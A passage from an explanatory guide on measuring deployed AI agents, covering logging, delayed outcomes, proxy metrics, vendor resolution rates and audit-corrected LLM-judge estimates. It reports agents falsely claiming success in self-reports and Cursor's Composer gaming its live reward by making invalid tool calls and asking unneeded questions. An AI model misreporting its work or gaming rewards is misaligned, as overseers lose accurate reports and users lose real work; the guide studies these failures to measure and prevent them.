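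Suppose the shop does this for 12 releases and finds agreement in 8, or 67%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 90%, which is too wide to rely on. An evaluation with no connection to live results would agree on at least 8 of the releases about 19% of the time. If agreement stayed at two thirds, the shop would need about 40 releases to rule out chance with 95% confidence. By then, the agent and the evaluation would probably have changed too much for the early releases to be relevant.

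But 8 out of 12 could also come from a very good evaluation. When two versions are almost equally good, luck in the choice of tasks can easily make the worse one score higher. The table gives the approximate chance that an evaluation scores the better version higher if its tasks are a perfect random sample of live work. It assumes that the two versions get different results on 13% of tasks, as in the earlier example.

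| True change in success rate | With 200 tasks | With 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 65% | 81% |
| 3 points | 88% | Over 99% |
| 5 points | 98% | Over 99% |
| 10 points | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If most of the shop's releases changed the live success rate by about one point, even a perfect set of 200 tasks would match the direction of the live change in only about 8 of 12 releases. The shop should therefore record the size of each change and its margin of error along with its direction. A release whose score rose by 8 points while live success fell by 4 would be much stronger evidence of a bad evaluation than several near ties, provided both changes were larger than chance could explain. Reading transcripts from that release could then show whether the tasks, the simulated customers or the graders caused the mismatch.

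This history leaves out versions the shop never released because they scored badly. Some may have been better than the agent customers got, and the shop would have no way of knowing. It also helps to write down each forecast before the live results arrive, since a wrong forecast is easy to excuse afterwards. Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the live figures, although they had updated their software after the model's release.

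An evaluation that predicts the effects of small changes poorly can still be useful for large ones. If a new prompt breaks the refund tool and lowers the success rate by 10 points, running 200 tasks will almost certainly reveal the drop before any customer loses money. The shop can then rerun the tasks from the same starting data to check that a repair worked. Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for fast, repeatable comparisons, and METR doesn't dispute that benchmarks are useful for comparing models.

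Evaluations can also cover situations that are too rare or too harmful to wait for in live use. The shop might see only one serious attempt a month to steal another customer's refund, but it can stage 500 in an afternoon of testing. When the agent is fooled in a test, the money goes to a made-up account.

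## Recording tool calls and outcomes

In live use, the money goes to a real account, and the shop can reconstruct what happened only from the records its software keeps. The harness carries out the tool calls, so it can easily record them. Outcomes are harder to record because they appear later and usually in another system, such as the payment ledger.

### What to log

| What to record | Example | Why the shop needs it |
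|---|---|---|
| Case, conversation and run numbers | Case C-7714, second conversation | To count a case once, even if the customer writes three times |
| Versions of the model, prompt and harness | Agent version 3.2 | To link a change in results to a change in the agent |
| Each tool call, with its arguments and reply | Refund $27 to the original card; "accepted" | To see what the agent did |
| Errors and retries | Timeout, then a second attempt | To find double payments |
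| Human interventions | Staff corrected the amount on 4 March | A case that staff had to repair counts as a failure |
| Time and cost | 61 seconds, 9,400 tokens | To compare the cost of two versions |
| A key to later records | Refund number RF-903 | To find the payment in the ledger |

The log should record each retry on a separate line. If a payment tool sends the money but times out before replying, the agent may try again and pay twice. A log that keeps only the last attempt would not show that there were two payments. The log should also show whether both attempts used the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment system recognise a repeated request and pay only once.

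OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to many of these fields. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs, and a span is its record of one timed operation, such as a tool call. The conventions have separate fields for the model a company requests and the model that responds. Recording both can help the shop explain a change in its success rate if the provider points the same name at a newer model. The conventions also have a field for a conversation number, but a refund case can take several conversations, so the shop has to add its own case number.

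OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, version 1.38 added details of tool calls and a record for evaluation results, and version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens. A chart that uses an old field name will be empty after an upgrade, so the log should record which version of the conventions it follows. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. They are still worth using because shared names make it easier to combine records from different tools.

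### Three levels of proof

A customer returns a scarf, and the shop owes her $27. The log of her case has six lines.

| Line | Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 10:02:11 | Harness | Run starts for case C-7714, agent version 3.2 |
| 2 | 10:02:40 | Order tool | Scarf, $27 paid, returned on 1 March |
| 3 | 10:03:05 | Harness | Agent calls the refund tool: $27, original card |
| 4 | 10:03:06 | Payment tool | "accepted", refund number RF-903 |
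| 5 | 10:03:12 | Agent | "Your $27 refund is complete." |
| 6 | 5 March, 09:30 | Ledger | RF-903 reversed, card account closed |

The agent's closing message is the weakest evidence, because the agent can write it whatever happened. The payment tool's reply is better, since it comes from outside the model, but "accepted" means only that the payment system took the request. The ledger is the system of record, the shop's authoritative database for payments, and it shows that the customer didn't get her money. The agent couldn't have known this at 10:03, but it was wrong to write "complete" when the tool had replied "accepted".

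The refund number connects the last line to the others. Without it, staff would have to match the reversal to a case by amount and date, which could easily go wrong on a day with several $27 refunds.

Other agents have other systems of record. For a coding agent, it may be the project's main repository.

Even the ledger shows only what happened to the money, which may differ from what should have happened. An audit is needed to find the agent's 5,000 wrong refusals a month, which leave no payment to look up, and its 3,000 improper refunds, whose entries look normal.

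### Agents' reports on their own work

A status field that the agent fills in records the agent's own claim, though it can look like an outcome once it is in a database. Advani also examined runs on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a status field. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished. The other two sometimes wrote "fail", but they still wrote "success" in 75.8% of their 1,879 failed runs with a status. The runs used older models such as GPT-4o, so the percentage may be out of date.

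Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether newer models can report how far a task has progressed. They ran agents on tau2-bench and told them to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. Before looking at the agent's tag, they worked out the correct one by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state. The state can't show whether an agent is still gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either tag on messages sent before the agent's first action.

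Eleven models attempted the full set of telecom tasks. Seven gave a tag at least 93% of the time, and the other four did so about 10% of the time or less. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right tag at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time when the task was partly done. Most wrong tags at that stage understated progress. Among the five models that were least accurate at that stage, 10% to 18% of the wrong tags marked the task as complete.

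Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 had the opposite problem. They tagged the stage correctly 74% to 100% of the time when the task was partly done, but only 48% to 64% of the time once it was complete, when all their wrong tags were for an earlier stage. (The GPT-6 Astra figures ignore a formatting error that would otherwise have reduced its score to zero.) These models may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved, which would be sensible, but a company that counted only tasks tagged as complete could miss about half of the finished work.

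In a second test, the researchers wrote 12 scheduling and customer-support scenarios to control when a report was due. Six of seven models reported correctly more often after the task was finished than before, by 29 to 89 percentage points. In many of the failures before the task was finished, the model gave no report or made a tool call instead. Telling the models the true stage of the task didn't generally close the gap, so not knowing the stage can't fully explain it.

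In one experiment, researchers removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. The task was as unfinished as before, but the rate of false completion reports across nine models rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. This rise reflects the combined effect of both changes. The refund agent is often in a similar position because the payment system completes the refund after the chat has ended.

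Few live agents have to produce such tags, so the error rates probably don't apply to ordinary closing messages. But the study is a good reason not to treat an agent's report as the outcome, especially because the errors go in both directions and vary between models. Wang and colleagues recommend checking progress reports against independent records wherever these exist.

Self-reports are also a poor way to choose between agents, because models differ in how often they falsely claim success. In Advani's customer-service data, GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of its failed runs and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. If two agents each resolved 80% of cases, always reported their successes, and made false claims at these rates, their self-reported success rates would be 83% and 96%. A business comparing those rates would choose the agent that made more false claims, even though both resolved the same share of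 cases.

Having a language model read the transcript may not help much. Advani tested whether five models could tell false claims of success from real ones, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to treat a confident closing message as proof of success. A much simpler program, trained on the words in each run, caught 72% of the false claims when it flagged 10% of runs, compared with 13% for the best of the five models. About half of its flags were false alarms, and it did worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones. The shop could train such a program on its own cases and use it to decide which refunds staff should look up first.

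### Waiting for late outcomes

The reversal in the example took two days to appear, and others take longer. To choose a waiting period, the shop can check how many days passed before each failure in its old cases came to light. It has to follow these cases for longer than any period it is considering, or it will miss the failures that take longest to appear.

In 12,000 of the shop's 100,000 monthly cases, the promised refund never arrives or is too small. If 60% of these failures show up in the ledger within 10 days of the request, 90% within 20 and nearly all within 30, a check at 20 days would miss about 1,200 failures a month and make the success rate look 1.2 points too high. Checking at 30 days is therefore reasonable, although the shop has to wait longer to find out how well a new version is doing.

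Until then, the shop should mark each case as pending unless a failure has already appeared. Of 1,000 cases that started on the same day, 72 would have payment failures by day 10 and 928 would be pending. Counting the pending cases as successes would give a success rate of 93%. Leaving them out would give 0%, because no case can be recorded as a success before the thirty-day check. The true rate is 80%, but the shop can't calculate it until that check is done.

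The same delay can make a new version look better than the old one. If the two versions are equally good but the shop compares ten-day-old cases from the new one with thirty-day-old cases from the old one, payment failures will appear to have fallen from 12% to about 7%. The shop should compare cases of the same age.

Some cases will still have no clear result after thirty days. The lack of a complaint doesn't show that the agent was right, since customers who believe a wrong refusal don't complain. The log should therefore have separate labels for "confirmed correct" and "no problem found". *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), notes, citing Dolin and colleagues, that the correct answers for live cases are often late, expensive or unavailable.

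When a late result arrives, the software should add a line to the log without changing the old ones. If it replaced "accepted" with "reversed", nobody could later work out what the shop knew when it made a decision. For the same reason, the new line should give both the date of the event and the date the shop learned of it.

### Missing records and sampling

Logs are rarely complete. Participants in NIST's workshops said that logging is difficult across distributed systems, where parts of one run happen on different machines. A crash can also destroy the last few spans of a run, and because runs that crash are more likely to fail, the remaining records will make the agent look better than it is.

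The shop can find some of the gaps by comparing the log with the ledger. If the log contains 61,000 accepted refund calls in a month but the ledger shows 61,900 refunds from the agent, at least 900 calls are missing. The shop can also count the runs that have a first line but no last line.

To save storage, companies often keep only a sample of their logs. They should sample whole cases rather than individual lines. If the software kept each line independently with a probability of 10%, the complete six-line log of the scarf refund would survive one time in a million.

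Another common method is to keep every run with an error and a small share of the rest. Of 100,000 runs, 4,000 might contain a tool error. If the shop keeps all of these and 5% of the other 96,000, its log has 8,800 runs, and 45% of them contain an error, although the true share is 4%. Weighting each error-free run by 20 corrects this, but only if the log records how likely each run was to be kept. A simpler solution is to store the numbers, versions, amounts and results for every case, which takes little space, and to sample only the full transcripts.

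### Private data

Refund conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes details of a customer's health or finances. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, a company records messages and the system prompt only if it opts in. Leaving out the messages protects customers' privacy, but then nobody can read what the agent told them.

Removing names from logs may not be enough to protect users' privacy. Chan and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, warn that times and details of an agent's activity could help outsiders identify its user. Researchers could instead study only aggregates. For example, Anthropic's tool Clio looks for patterns across many conversations. Its developers accept that it can't establish for certain what a user intended, and they describe a trade-off between privacy and detail.

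Aggregates also can't show whether refund RF-903 arrived, so the shop should match each case to the ledger before removing personal details and calculating totals. Few people need access to the matched records, and the shop can delete the transcripts once staff have had time to investigate late failures. If it deleted them after 14 days, nobody could read the conversation behind a refund that bounced on day 20.

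### Official guidance and legal duties

NIST's report draws on three workshops held in 2025 and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, compliance, and large-scale effects on society. The refund log would mainly help with the first two. The report describes problems and open questions but doesn't set rules about what to log. Workshop participants repeatedly asked for guidance on this, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

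The European Union's AI Act is more demanding, but its logging duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that these include certain uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The duties therefore probably apply to an agent that screens job applicants but not to a shop's refund agent.

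The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the law's requirement that the logs help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, follow its performance after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* states that providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, require something different. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) notes that Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for organisations that use these systems.

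None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Providers often give their agents new models, so they will have to work out whether a new model counts as a significant change.

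Providers of high-risk systems must also have a plan for monitoring them after release. The amended law no longer requires the European Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that providers must still have a plan and a monitoring system. The Commission must publish guidance, with a template that providers can use, by 2 September 2027.

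## Measuring success from logs

A good log covers nearly every run, but few of its entries show whether the agent succeeded. The shop can check refunds in its ledger, but many agents do work that has no such record. Companies therefore use proxies that are easier to observe, such as whether a user kept an edit or wrote again. Each of these can make an agent look better or worse than it is.

| Agent | Sign of success | Misleadingly good when | Misleadingly bad when |
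|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Edit stays in the code | Nobody has used the code yet | Someone rewrites good code to add a feature |
| Coding | Project merges the code | Reviewers repaired it first | Another developer solved the problem sooner |
| Support | Ticket closed, not reopened | Customer gives up or phones instead | Customer reopens it to ask something new |
| Support | No handover to staff | Agent keeps a case it should pass on | Policy requires a handover |
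| Any | Few interruptions | User isn't watching | User already has enough help and stops the agent |
| Any | Few repeat requests | User switches to another tool | User has a new but similar task |
| Any | Long runs without stopping | Agent is stuck | A faster model finishes sooner |

### Code that projects merge or keep

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which maintainers can merge or reject. On GitHub, where many projects keep their code, these decisions are public, so merge rates are easy to calculate. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 agent pull requests to find the reasons for these decisions. Only 35.7% of the rejections were clear failures by the agent. Another 31.2% had causes such as duplicate work or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related)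 Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that 22.1% of rejected fixes were closed because another pull request had solved the problem.

This affects comparisons between agents. In Peralta and colleagues' data, projects merged 71% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 54% of those from Devin, an agent that works with little supervision. But clear failures made up 48% of Codex's rejections and only 24% of Devin's. Multiplying these shares by the rejection rates gives a clear-failure rate of about 14% of all pull requests for Codex and 11% for Devin, a difference that could be due to chance. Because so many rejections are unexplained, the data can't show which agent is better, and the 17-point gap in merge rates is poor evidence that Codex is.

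Conversely, counting merged code as a success can overstate how well the agent did. In 15.4% of the merged pull requests, reviewers had asked for changes or made some themselves, so part of the credit belongs to them. Other merged code doesn't work as described. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine had no significant benefit or made things worse.

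Merging is probably still some evidence that a change works, because only 6 of the 23 rejected changes the researchers re-ran worked as claimed, although they tested these less thoroughly. But acceptance also depended heavily on the project, ranging from 33% in projects that had rarely merged other agent pull requests to 84% in those that usually had. An agent's merge rate could therefore rise because projects that merge more agent pull requests started using it.

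Code that survives for months seems like better evidence, but published studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts longer than people's. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines of code and analysed them in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests and whether renaming a variable counts as a change. For supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost none of the analyses found that developers changed the agents' code sooner than human code.

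When every line of code was counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner. But one edit can change hundreds of lines in the same project. When the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels. A company that tracks kept edits should therefore define a kept edit in advance and calculate its margin of error by project or user.

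### Interruptions and long runs

Users often interrupt an agent because it has misunderstood them. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding conversations, a user asked the agent to change a README file, which describes a project. The agent started running installation commands instead, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

Other interruptions have little to do with failure. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7%, users had received enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements.

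Interruptions also become more common as users gain experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. The share of sessions in which Claude could act without asking for approval also rose with experience, from about 20% to over 40%. New users tend to approve each action beforehand, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when necessary. A company's interruption rate could therefore nearly double simply because its users had learned to use the agent.

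The study also measured the length of Claude's turns, meaning how long it worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Users may have trusted Claude more or given it harder tasks. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled and, perhaps, as people returned from holiday projects to office work.

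Turn length is a poor measure of success because a more capable model may finish the same job faster, and several agents working in parallel can also shorten a turn. Anthropic had better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged both the difficulty and the success of these tasks, so the result is subject to the usual weaknesses of LLM judges.

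Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software uses its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% appeared to involve a human, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%).

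Anthropic couldn't reliably link these calls into sessions, so it couldn't follow a task from request to result. It also couldn't tell whether a financial trade had really gone through or was part of a test. A customer's staff might have reviewed an action in a system the log didn't cover. Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes labelled them as involving a human when none was involved. Privacy rules prevented researchers from reading the underlying data to check.

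Sampling individual calls also gives long runs more weight. If nine runs make one call each and a tenth makes 100, the tenth accounts for 92% of the calls. A percentage of tool calls can therefore differ greatly from a percentage of runs, and neither is a success rate.

### Resolution rates that count silence

Companies that sell support agents often report a resolution rate, and some charge for each resolution. Fin, a support agent from the software company Intercom, costs $0.99 per resolution. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or doesn't reply within 24 hours. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. It also doesn't charge if Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to staff. But Sher confirms in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a conversation counts as resolved if a frustrated customer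 leaves after an answer.

Salesforce, which sells business software, has a similar rule for its $2 Help Agent. According to Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, a conversation can count as a success only if it has at least two turns, the customer doesn't ask for a human, and any final feedback isn't explicitly negative. If it meets those conditions, silence counts as success after two hours in a text chat or ten minutes on a call. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, a Salesforce executive replied that the company has "no visibility into why or what they do next".

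Zendesk, another vendor, criticises rivals for counting abandoned chats as resolved. Its *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes an added check, in which a language model reviews the conversation to decide whether the agent solved the problem. This should catch irrelevant answers, but it can't show whether a promised refund arrived. Zendesk also treats one customer's visits through different channels as separate interactions, so a complaint by email may not affect the result for an earlier chat.

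These rules are easy to apply and give both sides a clear basis for billing. Many customers who stop replying do have what they need, but when a customer has asked for a refund, 24 hours is usually too soon to tell.

Suppose the refund agent answers all 100,000 monthly cases without a handover. Of the 12,000 customers whose refund is missing or too small, 2,000 return to the old chat and 4,000 email or phone. Nobody else gets in touch. A rule like Fin's would deduct only the 2,000 who return to the chat, giving a resolution rate of 98%. Counting contacts through every channel would lower this to 94%. The true rate is 80%, because contacts don't reveal the 6,000 customers who gave up on the money they were owed, the 5,000 who believed a wrong refusal, or the 3,000 who were overpaid.

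It is unclear how often customers return through another channel. evidueMaker (2026) asked users on Intercom's forum, in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, but nobody gave a measured rate. One participant, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had found only a handful of false resolutions in audits and mostly blamed the customers. That is one company's impression, and it may not hold for agents that issue refunds, which can fail in more ways than agents that only answer questions. Another participant suggested matching customers' email addresses and phone numbers across systems, flagging any new contact within three days and then within seven, and reading a sample of the flagged contacts to exclude those about new problems.

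A resolution rate also depends on its denominator. In an example from Fin, a company has 1,000 conversations. Fin is active in 750, gets a chance to answer in 500, and resolves 250, which is 25% of all conversations. Until mid-2026, Intercom would have reported a resolution rate of 33% (250 out of 750), but now it reports 50% (250 out of 500).

Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the company's resolution rate now includes "contained" resolutions, where the agent handled a request without human help, as well as "verified" ones, where further evidence confirmed success. Zendesk warned customers that their resolution rates might rise, although it still bills only for verified resolutions. Someone comparing two vendors should ask for the underlying counts, including how many resolutions were inferred only because the customer didn't reply.

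### When the mix of tasks changes

When a company replaces an agent with a new version, the overall success rate can fall even if the new version is better at every kind of task, because users may start giving it harder work.

| | Easy tasks | Success on easy | Hard tasks | Success on hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 80% | 90% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Version 2 | 50% | 92% | 50% | 45% | 68.5% |

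The overall rates are 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% for the old version and 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 45% = 68.5% for the new one. A manager who saw only these overall rates might bring back the old version, although the new one is better at both kinds of task.

The company can correct this by applying the same mix to both versions. With Version 1's mix, Version 2 would succeed on 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 45% = 82.6% of tasks, compared with Version 1's 80%. With Version 2's mix, Version 1 would succeed on 65%, compared with Version 2's 68.5%. The size of the improvement depends on the mix, but Version 2 does better with both.

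A change like this is likely when an agent improves, because users trust it with more. Users can also hold tasks back, as developers did in METR's second trial. Differences in task size cause a similar problem in comparisons between agents. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) counted code-quality problems in 1,210 merged fixes by five agents and found that most of the apparent differences between agents disappeared after allowing for how much code each fix changed.

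The company must label tasks as easy or hard using facts that the agent can't affect. If the shop called a refund case hard whenever the chat ran past ten messages, a version of the agent that kept chats shorter would cause some hard cases to be labeled easy. Order value would be a safer basis for the label. Even then, this month's hard cases may be harder than last month's in ways the label doesn't reflect, a problem that an A/B test largely avoids.

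### Abandonment, delay and attribution

Users stop sending messages both when they give up and when the agent succeeds, so abandonment can look like success in a log. Sharma and colleagues found that abandonment was especially common among inexperienced users, so an agent that attracts many newcomers may have more failures that its logs don't show.

A language model can look for signs of trouble in the text, but it misses many of them. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) compared two such methods on 70,450 support conversations from a fundraising platform. One labelled the customer's tone, and the other estimated satisfaction from 1 to 5. In the 5.55% of conversations that customers had rated, the satisfaction estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.47, compared with 0.36 for tone. When the satisfaction method flagged an unhappy customer, it was right 51% of the time,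 compared with 29% for tone. But each method found less than a third of the low ratings.

One customer wrote politely about a refund that wouldn't go through, thanked the agent, and then gave a rating of 1. From the text alone, the company would probably have counted the conversation as a success. Also, the correlations measure agreement with ratings, so they don't show how well either method detects whether a refund arrived.

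Waiting longer to measure outcomes gives a company more complete evidence but delays its decisions. Cursor, whose code editor developers used in METR's first trial, can release a new version of its coding model every five hours. It could release up to 144 versions in the thirty days it might wait to see whether edits last. A quick proxy, such as whether the user keeps an edit for an hour, can help find obvious faults, but the company should use older edits to check whether the proxy predicts what happens later.

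Attribution is doubtful when several people or systems contribute to a result. If the refund agent fails and staff send the money by hand, the ledger shows a correct payment, and anyone who matches payments to the agent's cases without checking who sent them would credit the agent. Under Intercom's rules, a conversation closed by a staff member can count as resolved by Fin, provided Fin had answered and not handed it over. Recording every human intervention helps, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the agent. To estimate that, a company would need to assign some cases to staff at random.

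### Training on live behaviour

Cursor also uses live proxies to train its model, Composer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, called a reward. Developers usually do this in simulated coding environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore lets real users try the current version, collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from their sessions, and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model, runs evaluations to catch serious regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good.

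Each cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because Cursor wants to train each version on data from that same version, or nearly so. Older data would make training harder and make the model more likely to repeat a rewarded behavior past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Random assignment makes it unlikely that a change in the mix of tasks explains these results. But Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, and the first two measures are probably close to what Cursor rewarded during training, so improvements in them are weaker evidence of better code than improvements in something Cursor didn't reward.

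Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded examples with such calls. Suppose a model fails 200 of 1,000 tasks and makes an invalid call in 150 of those. Discarding the 150 would raise the measured success rate from 80% to 94%, although the model completed no more tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

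The second trick was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of writing risky code. Suppose an accepted edit earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 1, and a question scores 0. An edit with a 30% chance of acceptance then earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the model scores better by asking, even when the request is clear. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but the reward kept pushing the model towards more questions and fewer edits. The company noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

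Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will react when it isn't. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. The reward didn't capture that in either of these cases. User reactions can expose some tricks, but people often approve of work they haven't checked, and those who leave give no useful reaction. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, since users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

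Bing had a similar problem long before companies trained agents this way. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes a bug that gave some Bing users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. The paper recommends measuring how often users come back instead. Rewarding fewer queries would have been risky too, since people also stop searching when they give up.

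A proxy used for training therefore needs a check that doesn't feed into the reward. If the shop trained its refund agent to reduce repeat contacts within a week, the agent might learn to tell customers that refunds take three weeks, or to pay claims that the policy forbids. Both habits would reduce repeat contacts. The ledger would show late or missing payments, but only an audit would find the payments that broke the policy. The shop should keep the audit's results out of the training data, or it will need another check.

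## Combining a small audit with many logged runs

An audit can find failures that ratings and logs miss, but auditing all 100,000 of the shop's monthly refund cases at ten minutes each would take more than 16,000 hours. The shop can instead have an LLM judge grade every case, use a small audit to measure the judge's mistakes, and correct the judge's result.

### Correcting a cheap score

Thirty days after a month's refund requests, a judge passes 85% of the 100,000 cases. Staff audit a random 1,000 of them and find that the agent truly resolved 78%. The judge had passed 84% of the same 1,000, so it was 6 points too generous. Because staff chose the cases at random, the judge was probably about 6 points too generous on the rest as well. The corrected estimate is

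85% + (78% − 84%) = 79%.

More generally, let f be the judge's verdict on a case (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and Y the true result. The estimate is

average of f over all cases + average of (Y − f) over the audited cases.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) and extended it to quantities other than averages. For averages, it uses an old formula from survey sampling. The scores it corrects can come from any source that covers every case, and the estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, because the formula uses the audit to measure and remove their bias.

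A poor score does make the estimate less precise. In the audit, the judge wrongly passed 8% of cases and wrongly failed 2%, so Y − f is −1 in 8% of cases, +1 in 2% and zero in the rest. Its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964, and the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.0964 / 1,000) ≈ 0.98 percentage points.

The judge's 85% adds almost no uncertainty because it covers every case. Without the judge, the standard error would be √(0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000), or 1.31 points. The judge therefore reduces the 95% margin from 2.6 points to 1.9, and the shop would have to audit about 1,800 cases to get the same margin without it.

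### Choosing how much to rely on the score

The judge passed slightly more of all cases (85%) than of the audited ones (84%), which suggests that the audit happened to draw slightly harder cases than average. The formula above adds this whole point to the auditors' 78%. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight w that controls how much of the difference to use:

average of Y over the audited cases + w × (average of f over all cases − average of f over the audited cases).

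A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. When the audit is a small fraction of all cases, the best weight is close to the covariance of Y and f divided by the variance of f. For the refund agent, that is 0.105 / 0.134, or about 0.78. The estimate becomes 78.8%, with a standard error of 0.95 points.

With a pass/fail judge, an easier calculation gives the same answer. In the audit, the agent had resolved 760 of the 840 cases that the judge passed (90.5%) and 20 of the 160 that it failed (12.5%). Applying these rates to all the judge's verdicts gives 0.85 × 90.5% + 0.15 × 12.5% = 78.8%.

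The weight matters most when the judge is bad. If a judge passed 85% of cases at random, the original formula would have a standard error of 1.73 points, which is worse than using the audit alone. The best weight would then be close to zero, and the shop's estimate would be almost as precise as one from the audit alone.

Combining the audit with optimally weighted scores from many more logged runs multiplies the audit's margin of error by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between a run's score and its true outcome.

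| Correlation with the truth | Margin is narrower by | Audits needed to match 1,000 without the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 29% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 56% | 190 |

The refund judge's correlation is 0.69. A weakly correlated score saves very little work, so it may be worth combining several signals into a better one. The shop could train a model to predict the true result from the judge's verdict, the length of the chat, repeat contacts and the customer's rating, with "no rating" as a possible value. The shop can then use ratings without assuming that the customers who rate are typical.

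### Measuring the judge's errors again for each version

Another common method uses the judge's error rates to correct its pass rate. In the audit, the judge passed 97% of true successes and failed 64% of true failures, so its 85% pass rate implies a true success rate of about 80%. But the standard error is about 1.4 points, slightly larger than with the audit alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples this method is always less precise than the prediction-powered estimate.

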